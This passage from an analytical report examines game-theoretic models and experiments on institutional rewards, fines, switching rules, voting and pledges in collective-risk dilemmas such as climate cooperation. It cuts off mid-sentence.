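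Polycentric arrangements might help even without fines. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) models players who can cooperate within coalitions, join them without contributing, or stay outside. Part of what a coalition produces is reserved for its members, and the rest spills over to everyone. If all members belong to one coalition, imitation destroys it however valuable the good is, for the same reason as in a collective-risk dilemma where the group is the whole population (N = Z).

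When members meet in several smaller, overlapping coalitions, the coalitions with more cooperators produce more. Cooperators are in these coalitions slightly more often because each adds a contribution to its own coalition. Imitators can therefore see some of the return on contributing. In a simulated population of 100, limiting coalition size raised both membership and the share of members who cooperated. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the gain to this extra information rather than to small groups as such, and suggest that decentralisation without overlap may not be enough. They assume that players behave the same way in every coalition and that all coalitions play the same game.

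The treatment of spillovers is less convincing. In the payoff equations, a member receives the shared part of the benefit only from their own coalitions. If that part reached everyone, cooperators and defectors would receive equal amounts of it. Imitators would then respond only to the part reserved for members, which is half of the benefit in the main example.

### The case for global institutions

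The 2013 comparison gives each group its own disaster, so a group that funds enforcement keeps the benefit. If one disaster instead threatens all 100 people and 75 contributions would prevent it, imitators behave as if there were no risk.

Local fines would then have to cover the entire cost of contributing. Punishers would overtake defectors at 17% of the population instead of 15%, which is still below the global quorum of 25%. But for everyone to keep contributing, about 13% of the population would have to be punishers, ten times the 1.3% that was enough with separate disasters. The 6% that exploration supplies would no longer be enough, and local institutions would rise and lapse much as the global one does. A global institution with a quorum of 5% could last.

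The spillover also weakens local institutions when governments reason about consequences. If 25 groups of four share the benefits equally, a group pays the full cost of its own enforcement but receives 4% of the gain. Vasconcelos found a similar problem in a model of voluntary contracts with penalties for members who defect. Players tended not to sign when outsiders received all the same benefits, a situation that cannot arise under a global institution that covers everyone.

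The reach of sanctions also matters. In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, Bodnar and Salathé (2012) placed players on a grid where they could share a public good with people too far away to punish. Shortening the reach of punishment lowered the average fine, but members of a punishment fund still paid their full contribution. Defectors could spread as soon as the average fine fell below what they saved by not contributing, so the outcome changed abruptly. Bodnar and Salathé concluded that the commons always benefits from sanctions with a longer reach. Given the costs in the punisher model, and leaving risk aside, a fine of 0.3 has to reach a defector at least 43% of the time for punishers to do better than defectors.

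Bodnar and Salathé's players cannot move, and the punisher model groups players at random. A real factory that faces a strict regulator can relocate to a place without one, a problem known in climate policy as emissions leakage. When 15% of the population are punishers, about half of all groups of four have no institution, so a polluter that could move would have many groups to choose from.

If defectors avoided half of their fines by moving between groups, and we ignore how their moves change the groups, punishers at r = 0.2 would overtake defectors at about 28% instead of 15%, and the local rule would be harder to start than the global one. If defectors could always find an unpoliced group, local fines would have no effect until almost every group had an institution, whereas defectors cannot escape a global institution by moving.

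If local institutions kept 90% of people contributing, the total would be well above a shared threshold of 75 out of 100, even if some groups fell short. The difficulty is keeping contributions that high when the benefits go to everyone. Local institutions could do it if failure also brought a separate local loss, or if members received benefits that outsiders did not. When the danger is entirely shared and defectors can move, a global institution does better in the models, provided it can start with the support of far fewer than a quarter of the population.

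## Rewards, punishments and switching under a fixed budget

The local and global institutions compared above spend their money only on fines, but they could reward contributors instead. If an institution keeps the payoff gap between contributors and defectors constant, rewards and fines have the same effect on behaviour and differ only in cost. With a fixed budget, they also differ in effect, because the size of each reward or fine depends on how many people the budget is divided among.

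In the model of Góis and colleagues, an outside institution has a budget of Nδ for each group of N players, or δ per member. It spends this money either on rewarding the group's cooperators or on fining its defectors. In a group with j cooperators, each cooperator gains Nδ/j under rewards, and each defector loses Nδ/(N − j) under fines. Either way, each unit spent changes the group's total payoff by one unit. The rest of the game is the basic collective-risk dilemma. As before, r is the actual risk, although Góis and colleagues sometimes call it perceived risk.

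### What the same budget buys

Take a large population in which a share x cooperates. A cooperator with k contributing partners receives Nδ/(k + 1), and averaging this over all possible groups gives the incentive gap under rewards. The same calculation for fines gives its mirror image:

$$s_R(x) = \delta\,\frac{1-(1-x)^N}{x}, \qquad\qquad s_F(x) = \delta\,\frac{1-x^N}{1-x}.$$

*The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) derives both expressions for a public goods game without a threshold. Both apply unchanged to games with a threshold, because neither depends on whether the group succeeds. In the first, 1 − (1 − x)^N is the probability that a group contains at least one cooperator to reward, and dividing by x shares the money among the cooperators.

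When almost nobody cooperates, a lone cooperator receives the group's whole budget, a reward of Nδ. If the budget funds fines instead, it is spread over the entire group and each defector loses only δ. Near full cooperation, each cooperator receives a reward of δ, and a lone defector faces a fine of Nδ.

In groups of six with a threshold of three, c = 0.1, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the barrier without incentives is at 20% cooperators and the coexistence point is at 63%. Under rewards, the first cooperator receives 0.12, which exceeds the cost of contributing, so the barrier disappears. The reward shrinks as more people claim it, but by then contributions have begun to determine whether groups reach the threshold. Cooperation grows to 69%, and 92% of groups succeed.

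With fines, the first cooperator still earns 0.08 less than the defectors, and the barrier falls only to 16% cooperators. A population that gets past it settles at 80% cooperators, where 98% of groups succeed. Full cooperation is now stable too, since a lone defector would save 0.1 but lose 0.12. However, the population reaches full cooperation only if it starts above 92% cooperators. Between 80% and 92%, cooperation falls back to 80% because too many defectors share the fine and too few contributions determine whether a group succeeds.

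### Low and high thresholds

Góis and colleagues calculated group achievement for a population of 50 in groups of ten, with c = 0.1 and δ = 0.025. When three of the ten had to contribute, rewards did better than fines at low risk, and fines were only marginally ahead when the risk was very high. When seven had to contribute, the two tools were about equally effective overall, with fines somewhat ahead. (The text calls this advantage slight, and a figure caption calls it sizeable.)

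The replicator equation helps explain the pattern. The table uses the same values and an actual risk of 0.5, but assumes a very large population.

| Threshold | Incentive | Cooperators reached from none | Next barrier | Stable level beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | none | 0% | 11% | 36% |
| 3 of 10 | rewards | 47% | none | none |
| 3 of 10 | fines | 0% | 9% | 45% |
| 7 of 10 | none | 0% | 54% | 78% |
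| 7 of 10 | rewards | 24% | 40% | 83% |
| 7 of 10 | fines | 0% | 44% | 100% |

With the low threshold, the coexistence point lies below one half, where a reward is worth more than a fine. Rewards are therefore better at both starting cooperation and raising the level it reaches. Fines could also sustain full cooperation, but only in a population that already had about 77% cooperators. Raising the risk to 0.9 moves the coexistence point just past one half. Cooperation then reaches 53% with fines and 52% with rewards, which is consistent with the marginal advantage Góis and colleagues found for fines.

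With the high threshold, rewards get cooperation started, but it stalls at 24%. By then the budget is split among many recipients, while groups are still too far from seven contributors for one more to matter much. Between 24% and 40%, cooperators' payoffs are at most 0.01 below defectors', so chance can easily carry a population of 50 through this range. With fines, the barrier to cooperation is higher, but full cooperation follows once the population crosses it.

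Rewards also work when there is no risk, because the money alone keeps about 23% of people contributing. At that level, 42% of groups have at least three contributors, but only 0.2% have at least seven. Rewards therefore do well at low risk when the threshold is low, but not when it is high.

Long-run averages can hide how uneven the results of fines are. For a threshold of five, a risk of 0.5 and δ = 0.02, Góis and colleagues found that a population under fines spent most of its time near one of the two extremes of cooperation, more often the low one. Under rewards, it mostly stayed at intermediate levels.

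A companion article, *The carrot and the stick in climate action*, recommends designing good rewards "instead of tampering with sticks". That is sound advice for low thresholds, but Góis and colleagues concluded that an institution had to use both rewards and punishments when the threshold was high and the risk was low.

### Reward first, then punish

This way of combining rewards and punishments comes from *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015), which uses an ordinary public goods game, where every contribution adds the same amount to the common pool. The institution in that game could divide its budget between rewards and punishments in any proportion, and could change the proportion as cooperation spread.

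If it spends a fraction w on rewards and the rest on fines, the incentive gap is

$$w\,s_R(x) + (1-w)\,s_F(x).$$

This is linear in w, so no mixture beats the better of the two tools. As x rises, the reward gap falls and the fine gap grows. The two gaps are mirror images, so they cross at x = 1/2. The institution should therefore spend everything on rewards while fewer than half of the population cooperates, and everything on fines after that. Góis and colleagues showed that the rule also holds in the collective-risk dilemma. Risk and threshold affect the game's payoffs but not which tool produces the larger gap.

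Under this policy, the gap is smallest at the switch, where it is 2δ(1 − 2^−N), or almost 2δ. With rewards or fines alone, the minimum is δ. In an ordinary public goods game, switching can therefore take a population from no cooperation to full cooperation on roughly half the budget that either tool would need alone.

The saving can be much larger in a collective-risk dilemma, because contributions are often decisive at intermediate levels of cooperation, where the incentive is weakest. In the example with groups of six, switching with a budget of δ = 0.02 raises cooperation from zero to 80%. A slightly larger budget, δ = 0.022, leads to full cooperation from any starting point. Rewards alone would need more than 0.1 per member to make full cooperation stable, and fines alone would need more than 0.1 per member to start cooperation from zero.

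Chen and colleagues also found that the total cost of restoring full cooperation after one member defected was 1,000 to 100,000 times as high with rewards as with fines or switching, because rewards go to everyone who never stopped cooperating. Switching was also the cheapest way to establish cooperation. On a grid where people played with their neighbours, rewards first produced scattered clusters of cooperators, and fines then helped them grow and merge. With δ = 0.22 and a contribution of 1, switching spread cooperation from one person to the whole grid, while spending the same budget only on rewards left a mix of cooperators and defectors.

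Minimising cost instead of maximising the effect of a budget leads to the same rule. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) let an institution maintain a constant gap by rewarding all cooperators or fining all defectors, whichever is cheaper at the time. If the two tools are equally efficient, the institution switches from rewards to fines when half the population cooperates. The saving depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs. The formulas that Duong and colleagues later derived for the collective-risk dilemma imply that, under very weak selection, switching in a population of 50 costs about 31% as much as either tool alone. Under very strong selection, with an incentive large enough to favour cooperation at any number of cooperators, switching costs the same as using only fines.

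### Switching too early or too late

An institution that misjudges the level of cooperation will switch from rewards to punishments at the wrong time. Góis and colleagues varied the switching point for groups of ten with a threshold of three. At low risk, switching late did much less harm than switching early, so they advise an institution that cannot measure cooperation precisely to keep rewarding for longer. At high risk, switching early was slightly less harmful than switching late.

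At an actual risk of 0.2, for instance, rewards bring a large population to about 38% cooperators, and 81% of groups reach the threshold. Because cooperation never reaches 50%, it makes no difference whether the institution plans to switch to fines at 50% or 70%. But if it switches at 20%, cooperation stops rising there, and only 32% of groups reach the threshold. At that level of cooperation, fines are too weak to make up for the cost of contributing, so any further increase in cooperation reverses.

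At a risk of 0.9, fines can sustain cooperation once about 6% of the population contributes. Switching to fines at 20% is therefore harmless, and the population continues to the slightly higher coexistence point that fines support.

The advice to switch late is less convincing for high thresholds, which Góis and colleagues did not include in this test. If seven of ten must contribute and r = 0.5, an institution that waits for 90% cooperation before switching will never switch, because rewards hold cooperation at 83%. About 92% of groups succeed at that level. If the institution switched at 50% instead, cooperation would rise to 100% and it could stop spending.

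### When the tools are not equally efficient

If one unit of spending changes payoffs by a units when used for rewards and by b units when used for fines, the best switching point is where a·s_R equals b·s_F, which is close to x = a/(a + b) in large groups. If fines are half as efficient as rewards, the institution should keep rewarding until about two-thirds of the population cooperates. If fines are one and a half times as efficient, it should switch at about 40%. International fines are hard to impose, which is another reason to switch late in climate policy.

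Experiments don't settle which tool is more efficient. Balliet, Mulder and van Lange (2011), in *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, combined 187 measured effects from social dilemma experiments. The average effect on cooperation was 0.51 standard deviations for rewards and 0.70 for punishments, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures measure how much behaviour changed, but the model requires the change in payoffs per unit spent.

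Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, analysed experiments closer to the model. In each of 50 rounds, an institution rewarded or fined one member of a four-person group. Fines raised contributions significantly, rewards alone did not, and using both worked best. Players mainly adjusted their contributions towards those of the rest of their group. They did not seem to imitate whoever earned most, although the model assumes they do. This weakens the case for the exact switching point, but the benefit of combining rewards and fines is consistent with the theory.

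People who choose incentives themselves don't follow the policy either. Chen and colleagues note that participants in several experiments began by rewarding one another and switched to punishment as contributions fell, whereas the model's policy is to punish once contributions have risen.

Fines and rewards also affect total welfare differently. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, measure welfare as everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending. If a unit spent on rewards raises a cooperator's payoff by one unit, welfare doesn't change. A unit spent on fines lowers welfare by two units, because the institution spends one and a defector loses another.

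Their analysis covers games without a threshold, but the same accounting changes the ranking in the example with groups of six. Rewards give a net payoff of 0.89 per person at the 69% coexistence point. Fines give 0.88 at the 80% point, although more groups succeed. Having no incentives gives 0.87 at 63%. If the institution kept the fines as revenue, the net payoff under fines would be slightly higher than under rewards. Full cooperation gives 0.90 under fines, because nobody pays one.

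### The budget and the people it is meant to influence

In the calculations with groups of ten, the institution has a budget of 0.25 per group, nearly as much as the 0.30 total cost of the three contributions needed to prevent the disaster. If the institution could buy what contributors provide, it would need only 0.05 more to prevent the disaster itself. With a threshold of seven, the required contributions cost 0.70, so incentives have a clearer advantage over direct provision.

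Rewards work even more like simple purchases when one disaster threatens everyone (N = Z), because imitators then respond only to the incentive. With δ = 0.025 and c = 0.1, cooperation stops growing when a quarter of the population contributes, the point at which the reward per contributor equals the cost of contributing. Fines sustain cooperation only if more than three-quarters already contribute. Switching between rewards and fines closes the gap between these two levels only if 2δ > c, which would require more than twice this budget.

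The models also assume that the money for incentives is available. Chen and colleagues found that charging everyone an equal tax to fund the incentives left the dynamics unchanged, since it lowers all payoffs by the same amount. In Sasaki's model, all participants pay an entrance fee. He found that if people can stay out and avoid the fee, fines large enough to stabilise full cooperation will also bring it about from any starting point. People cannot opt out in this way when a disaster affects everyone. Neither model allows people to take part without paying for the incentives, as ordinary cooperators do in Sasaki and Uchida's voluntary reward fund.

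To switch between rewards and punishments, the institution must know how many people cooperate. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be costly. Chen and colleagues report that errors by players or the institution did not change their main results, and that when players were arranged on a grid, using information about each neighbourhood worked better than using a population-wide average. For climate policy, the harder problem might be that governments report their own contributions and know that the total determines whether the institution rewards or punishes.

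Players in these models never anticipate a change of policy, but real people could delay cooperating until a reward programme begins, or keep cooperation low so that it continues. The shared budget discourages waiting somewhat, because the first cooperator in a group of six gets 0.12 and later ones get much less. Keeping cooperation just below one half to avoid the switch to fines would also leave the population worse off in that example. About a third of groups would fail, and the average payoff would be 0.80, compared with 0.90 at the 80% coexistence point under fines. But a programme that paid only people who had previously defected, or raised its offer whenever too few accepted, would give cooperators a reason to defect before accepting a reward.

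Even without such tactics, members might resist the switch. With permanent rewards, cooperators and defectors in the example both get 0.91, compared with 0.90 after a switch to fines. They are better off with rewards only because somebody else provides the money. If they paid the 0.02 per person themselves, they would have 0.89 and would prefer the switch.

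## When members fund the incentives and choose their kind

In the model of Góis and colleagues, an outside body pays for the rewards and fines. If members have to raise the money themselves, the kind of incentive also affects who is willing to pay. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies this by adding rewards to the punisher model, in which some contributors also pay a tax to an institution that fines defectors.

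The taxpayers, called executors, each contribute 0.1 to the public good and pay a tax of 0.03. If there are enough executors, the institution adds 0.3α to every contributor's payoff and takes 0.3(1 − α) from every defector's. When α = 1 it gives only rewards, and when α = 0 it imposes only fines, as in the original punisher model. As before, 100 people play in groups of four that need three contributors, and the quorum is 25%, so one executor in a group is enough for a local institution.

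At an actual risk of r = 0.2, group achievement was 56.60% when local institutions only fined defectors and 99.87% when they only rewarded contributors.

### Why one rewarder can start an institution

This difference follows from the payoff equations. In the table, Γ is the pivotal probability and F is the chance that at least one of a player's three partners is an executor. The population is large and the institutions are local.

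| Difference in average payoff | Only fines | Only rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators minus defectors | rΓ − 0.10 + 0.3F | rΓ − 0.10 + 0.3F |
| Executors minus defectors | rΓ − 0.13 + 0.3F | rΓ + 0.17 |
| Executors minus cooperators | −0.03 | 0.27 − 0.3F |

Ordinary cooperators have the same advantage over defectors under both schemes, and only the executors' position changes. One executor is enough to create an institution, so an executor who gives rewards always has one in their group and always receives 0.3 from it.

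A lone rewarder among defectors therefore pays 0.13 in contribution and tax, receives 0.3 and ends up 0.17 ahead. With the selection strength used here (β = 5), a defector who compares payoffs with the rewarder switches to rewarding with probability 0.70. A lone punisher also pays 0.13 but receives nothing. The fine hits only three of the 99 defectors, those in the punisher's group, so the punisher ends up about 0.12 behind the average defector. A defector who compares payoffs with the punisher switches to punishing with probability 0.35.

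Rewards also change what happens after cooperation has spread. Punishers always earn less than ordinary cooperators, who slowly displace them. Rewarders, however, earn more as long as they make up less than about 54% of the population, because ordinary cooperators sometimes land in a group without an institution and miss the reward. This limits second-order free-riding, and the population settles into a mixture of rewarders and ordinary cooperators with hardly any defectors.

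Sun and colleagues' results for a global institution support this explanation. At the same risk, group achievement was 0.07% with either rewards or fines. A global institution rewards either every contributor or none, so an executor has no better access to the reward than a cooperator.

Sun and colleagues conclude that pure reward is the best policy for local institutions, but most of the benefit doesn't require pure reward. A lone executor can spread once the reward part of the incentive, 0.3α, exceeds 0.13, which means α above about 0.43. This fits their finding that group achievement rises quickly at first as α increases, then slowly.

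The quorum matters more, because if an institution needed two executors, the first would receive no reward, however large the reward was. The first protective cooperators in the model by Li and colleagues have the same problem. With a quorum of two, rewarders in Sun and colleagues' model would overtake defectors at about 15% of the population, exactly the share at which punishers do with a quorum of one. Once established, rewarders would still last longer than punishers, because an executor who completes the quorum gains a reward that an ordinary cooperator in the same position would not get.

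### Rewards that nobody has paid for

Sun and colleagues describe the reward as going to cooperators, but in their equations executors receive it too. They suggest in their discussion of limitations that this may explain the success of rewards, and leave the question to future work. The table largely confirms this explanation, because if executors could not receive the reward, a lone executor would be 0.13 behind the defectors and could not spread.

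The larger problem is that the taxes don't cover the rewards. A lone rewarder pays a tax of 0.03 and receives 0.3. If the other three members also contribute, the same tax triggers total payments of 1.2. At the stable mixture of rewarders and cooperators, the institutions pay out about 0.29 per person and collect about 0.016. Somebody else must supply the remaining 0.27 per person, or about 1.08 for each group of four.

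The subsidy is large for this game. The three contributions a group needs cost 0.30 in total, so an outside funder could buy them for less than a third of the subsidy. The subsidy also exceeds the expected loss from disaster, which is 0.2 per person. It isn't wasted, though, because the members receive it.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they place no limit on the budget. They make the same assumption for fines, where a tax of 0.03 can take 0.3 from each of three defectors. The assumption is more realistic for fines, because an institution has to pay for enforcement but doesn't have to supply the 0.3. In *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) also point out that a threat doesn't have to be carried out when people comply, so it can be reused in the next round, whereas a reward must be paid each time someone complies.

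Setting both incentives at 0.3 therefore compares a heavily subsidised reward with a threat that may cost little to maintain. The difference between 99.87% and 56.60% shows how much a subsidy to founders can help an institution start, but it is poor evidence that members should spend their own money on rewards.

### When payouts depend on what members pay

Sun and colleagues also studied flexible incentives, which depend on how much the executors pay. The institution multiplies the taxes by a factor δ and divides the result equally among the group's contributors as rewards or among its defectors as fines.

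A lone rewarder now receives 0.03δ and pays 0.13, so rewarders can spread from a single individual only if the multiplier δ exceeds about 4.3. A lower multiplier is enough in Sasaki and Uchida's reward fund because its rewarders pay in more. Sun and colleagues' main examples use multipliers of 1.4 and 3, which are too small for a tax of 0.03. Those examples also use a risk of 0.35, at which groups of four can sustain cooperation without any incentive.

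Rewards still led to higher group achievement than fines, but the improvement over having no institution was much smaller than with fixed incentives. In one set of calculations with a multiplier of 2, almost no groups succeeded, whatever the mixture of rewards and fines.

Rewards keep some of their advantage because part of the tax returns to the person who paid it. With δ = 3, in a group where all four members contribute, an executor gets back three-quarters of what they pay. Funding rewards then costs 0.0075 more than ordinary cooperation, compared with 0.03 for funding fines. Cooperators still displace rewarders, but only about a quarter as fast as they displace punishers.

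Without a multiplier (δ = 1), a reward fund that only contributors pay into cannot help contributors as a whole. It collects money from some of them and gives it to all of them, so on average they remain as far behind the defectors as before. A voluntary reward fund therefore depends on outside money or high-return investments. Fines can still help without either because they lower defectors' payoffs.

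### Voting between rewards and fines

In the model by Garrido and colleagues, members choose between rewards and fines. The population contains cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders. Punishers and rewarders contribute to the public good and pay a tax of 0.03, and only they may vote. If a group of eight has at least two taxpayers, it gets an institution that spends twice the taxes it collects. If most voters are rewarders, the institution rewards all contributors. If most are punishers, it fines all defectors, and if the vote is tied, it spends half on each.

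Garrido and colleagues compared this with simpler institutions by calculating the actual risk at which group achievement reaches 50%, in a population of 140 where six of eight members must contribute:

| Local institution | Risk at which group achievement is 50% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Only fines | 0.695 |
| Only rewards | 0.675 |
| Members vote | 0.640 |

Rewards again do better than fines, but they lower the required risk by only 0.02. A rewarder pays 0.03 and can receive at most 0.06 from the institution, so the net gain covers less than a third of the cost of contributing. The risk of disaster has to provide the rest of the incentive. At r = 0.2, almost every group succeeded in Sun and colleagues' model with fixed rewards, but voting does not restore cooperation at that risk. Below r = 0.5, a population of 70 still spends most of its time close to full defection. The contrast is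 due partly to the limit on payouts and partly to Garrido and colleagues' use of larger groups and a quorum of two.

Voting gives a population two routes out of defection. At r = 0.8, a large population without institutions has a barrier at about 46% contributors and a coexistence point at about 90%, so the main difficulty is crossing the barrier. In simulations that started near full defection, some populations crossed it when rewarders became common while punishers stayed rare. Others crossed it when punishers increased and rewarders were few, which happened about a fifth as often. Institutions that can only reward leave only the first route open, and those that can only fine leave only the second. Garrido and colleagues use this to explain why voting gives a better result.

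The route through rewarders is more common partly because of how the money is divided. Two taxpayers give an institution 0.12 to spend. If the other six members defect, this buys a reward of 0.06 for each taxpayer or a fine of 0.02 for each defector. Once six of the eight contribute, the same money buys a reward of 0.02 or a fine of 0.06. Rewards are therefore more useful at the start and fines later, just as they are under a fixed budget.

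But players in this model vote the same way whatever their group needs. A rewarder always votes for rewards, even if fining the last two defectors would do more. In the cooperative state at r = 0.8, the population of 70 has on average about 52 cooperators, 7 rewarders, 6 punishers and 5 defectors. Slightly under half of its groups would have the two taxpayers needed for an institution, and because rewarders and punishers are almost equally common, each vote is about as likely to favour rewards as punishment. Members who changed their vote as cooperation spread might do considerably better.

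Some of the improvement may also come from how the model handles random exploration. A player who explores is equally likely to adopt any of the other strategies. With cooperators, defectors and one kind of taxpayer, a defector who explores starts paying the tax half the time. With two kinds of taxpayer, this happens two-thirds of the time, and a cooperator who explores becomes a defector a third of the time instead of half. Adding a strategy that contributes therefore favours cooperation even if nobody votes. Exploration happens in only one in 140 revisions, but populations depend on it to leave full defection. A model with two identical kinds of rewarder would show how much of the drop from 0.675 to 0.640 is due to voting.

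Real groups also tend to vote for rewards, at least when rewards are generous. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, ran a ten-round public goods experiment, without a threshold, in groups of four. Some groups could vote to let members reward one another, punish one another, or do neither. Groups almost always chose rewards when each unit a member spent changed another member's payoff by three units, but preferred neither option when it changed the payoff by only one. They rarely chose punishment, although it sustained higher contributions than rewards did.

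When a reward gives the recipient three units for each unit the giver spends, the experimenters supply the other two, so the reward adds money to the group. A one-to-one reward only moves money between members. Rewards may therefore have been popular in the experiment for the same reason that they succeed in Sun and colleagues' model. Groups in the experiment also contributed more under rules they had chosen than under the same rules imposed by the experimenters, a benefit of voting that the models leave out.

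### Making defectors share the cost

Rewards can work without a subsidy if defectors also pay for them. In *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019) assume that everyone pays a fee before playing an ordinary public goods game. They compare average payoffs instead of levels of cooperation. This favours rewards, because fines reduce the group's total payoff. When players never chose at random, a mixture of rewards and fines gave the highest average payoff at intermediate fees, and rewards alone did best at low and high fees. When players chose at random 10% of the time, rewards alone did best at every fee.

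The same arrangement would work well in Sun and colleagues' groups of four at r = 0.2, without outside money. If every member, including defectors, pays 0.03 and each group divides the money among its contributors, a group's only contributor receives 0.12, which exceeds the 0.1 cost of contributing. Under the replicator equation, a large population then goes from no contributors to about 85%, where 89% of groups reach the threshold. The average payoff is about 0.89, compared with 0.80 if everyone defects.

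This levy is no larger than the tax that executors pay voluntarily. It succeeds because it transfers money from defectors to contributors, while a voluntary fund can only transfer money among contributors. But someone has to collect the levy from unwilling members, so the reward scheme still depends on a threat of punishment. Enforcing such a levy would require much of the authority that groups of states lack.

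Temporary outside funding might help create that authority. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) models a matching fund, in which an outside source adds to rewarders' donations. The fund rewards everyone who contributes to the public good and gives an extra bonus to those who also pay for punishment. Punishers can then spread even when they are very rare. They fine both defectors and cooperators who don't pay for punishment, and eventually take over the population. The reward fund disappears along the way, so the outside source no longer has to pay.

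Sasaki and colleagues' main model has no threshold and assumes that punishers will fine people who contribute but do not pay for enforcement. They leave open how a population would come to accept such fines. Without the fines, these contributors could displace the punishers once the matching fund was gone. In a collective-risk dilemma, this would matter most when the risk is too low for cooperation to last by itself.

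## Pledges and prior commitments

States that lack the money or authority for rewards and fines can still announce what they plan to do, or sign an agreement before anyone contributes.

A pledge that costs nothing to make or break can only change beliefs. In a group of six that needs three contributors, with c = 0.1 and an actual risk of r = 0.2, a player who thinks each of the others will contribute with a probability of 40% has a 35% chance of being pivotal. Contributing then prevents an expected loss of only 0.07, less than it costs. If two of the others pledge to contribute, the other three announce that they won't, and the player believes them all, the chance of being pivotal rises to one and contributing prevents an expected loss of 0.2.

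A commitment with compensation changes payoffs, because anyone who commits and then defects has to pay the others. It works like a fine that applies only to people who accepted it beforehand. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to AI developers in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

An agreement with a participation minimum takes effect only if enough parties join. The minimum changes each party's chance of being pivotal, because one refusal can release everyone else from contributing.

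### Pledges in a threshold game

Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel (2010), in *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, added pledges and inequality to the 2008 experiment, keeping the €40 endowments, the €120 target and a 50% risk of loss. The rules fixed everyone's payments for the first three of the ten rounds. In equal groups, each player paid €2 per round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 per round and three paid nothing, which left the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40.

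In half of the groups of each type, players announced after round three how much they would give over the remaining seven rounds. After round seven, they made new announcements for the last three. Everyone saw the pledges and knew that they weren't binding. The number of groups that reached the target was:

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

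The journal version, *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), concludes that communication increases success "dramatically", but the evidence is weaker than that word suggests. With pledges, 13 of 20 groups succeeded, compared with 7 of 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

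There is good reason, however, to expect pledges to have an effect. After the fixed rounds, a player in an equal group had €34. If everyone then gave €2 per round, each would keep €20 for certain. If nobody gave any more, each would keep €17 on average. Tavoni and colleagues compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate too, but risky if they might not. Players who expect their group to reach the target have little reason to break a pledge, since breaking it could cost them their own savings. Unequal groups pledged an average of €71 for the last seven rounds and gave €72.

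Inequality made it harder to agree on who should pay. The group still needed €84 after the fixed rounds. If everyone paid €14, the poor would keep €14, the same as they could expect on average if all payments stopped. If the rich paid €20 and the poor €8, so that everyone had given €20 over the whole game, the rich would keep €20, which was also their average if payments stopped. Any division between these two left both groups better off on average than stopping, but the rich could defend the first as fair and the poor could defend the second.

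In a questionnaire, 95% of the poor players and 72% of the rich said that €3 per round was a fair amount for the rich to pay. In successful groups, rich and poor players each gave about €20 on average over the whole game. In groups that kept trying but failed, the rich gave €16 and the poor €21. The journal version adds that rich players in successful groups signalled early that they were willing to redistribute, and a pledge is an easy way to signal this.

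### Pledges when free-riding still pays

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied a game in which trust is not enough. Each member of a group of five had 5 chips worth €0.10 each, 15 chips worth €1 each, and €19 that they could lose but not contribute. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05. A disaster would cost each member €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and its probability then fell steadily to zero at 100 chips.

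Above 50 chips, contributing one more expensive chip costs a player €1, earns them €0.05 and reduces their expected loss by €0.40. This leaves them €0.55 worse off, although the group as a whole gains. A player therefore does better by keeping their expensive chips, even if everyone else contributes all of theirs.

Every group chose a collective target, made non-binding pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, players also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grading imitated the review process in the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

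In every treatment, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading at the end had the largest effect on contributions, which were 19% higher than without a review. That lowered the average probability of disaster from 84% to 62%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Reviews had clearer effects on targets and pledges. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, enough for at least an even chance of avoiding disaster, and six contributed 50 or fewer.

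Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. When players graded one another at the end, a higher pledge led to a worse grade for the same contribution. Bad grades carried no penalty, though, and free-riding spread. The six least successful groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that such members led others to cut their contributions in the second stage.

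All 39 groups could make pledges, so the experiment measures the effect of reviews, not of pledges. The contrast between kept and broken pledges is what one would expect from the incentives, but it is only suggestive because the experiment also differs from the one by Tavoni and colleagues in group size, number of rounds and much else.

### Who pays to arrange a commitment

A commitment needs consequences if people still gain more by free-riding. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, model this in a public goods game without a threshold or a disaster. Each contributor puts in c, and the total is multiplied by a factor m and shared equally among all N members. (The paper calls this factor r, which this report uses for risk.) Since m is smaller than N, each contributor gets back less than c from their own contribution.

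Before the game, some players propose a commitment to contribute and split an arrangement cost ε among themselves. Anyone who commits and then defects pays compensation κ, which the proposers share. The population also contains players who always contribute, defectors who refuse to commit, fake committers who accept and then defect, and commitment free-riders who contribute if someone else arranges a commitment but never arrange one themselves.

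Han and colleagues ask when proposers are more likely to take over a population of each rival type than the reverse. In a large population, they are favoured over commitment free-riders and fake committers, respectively, when

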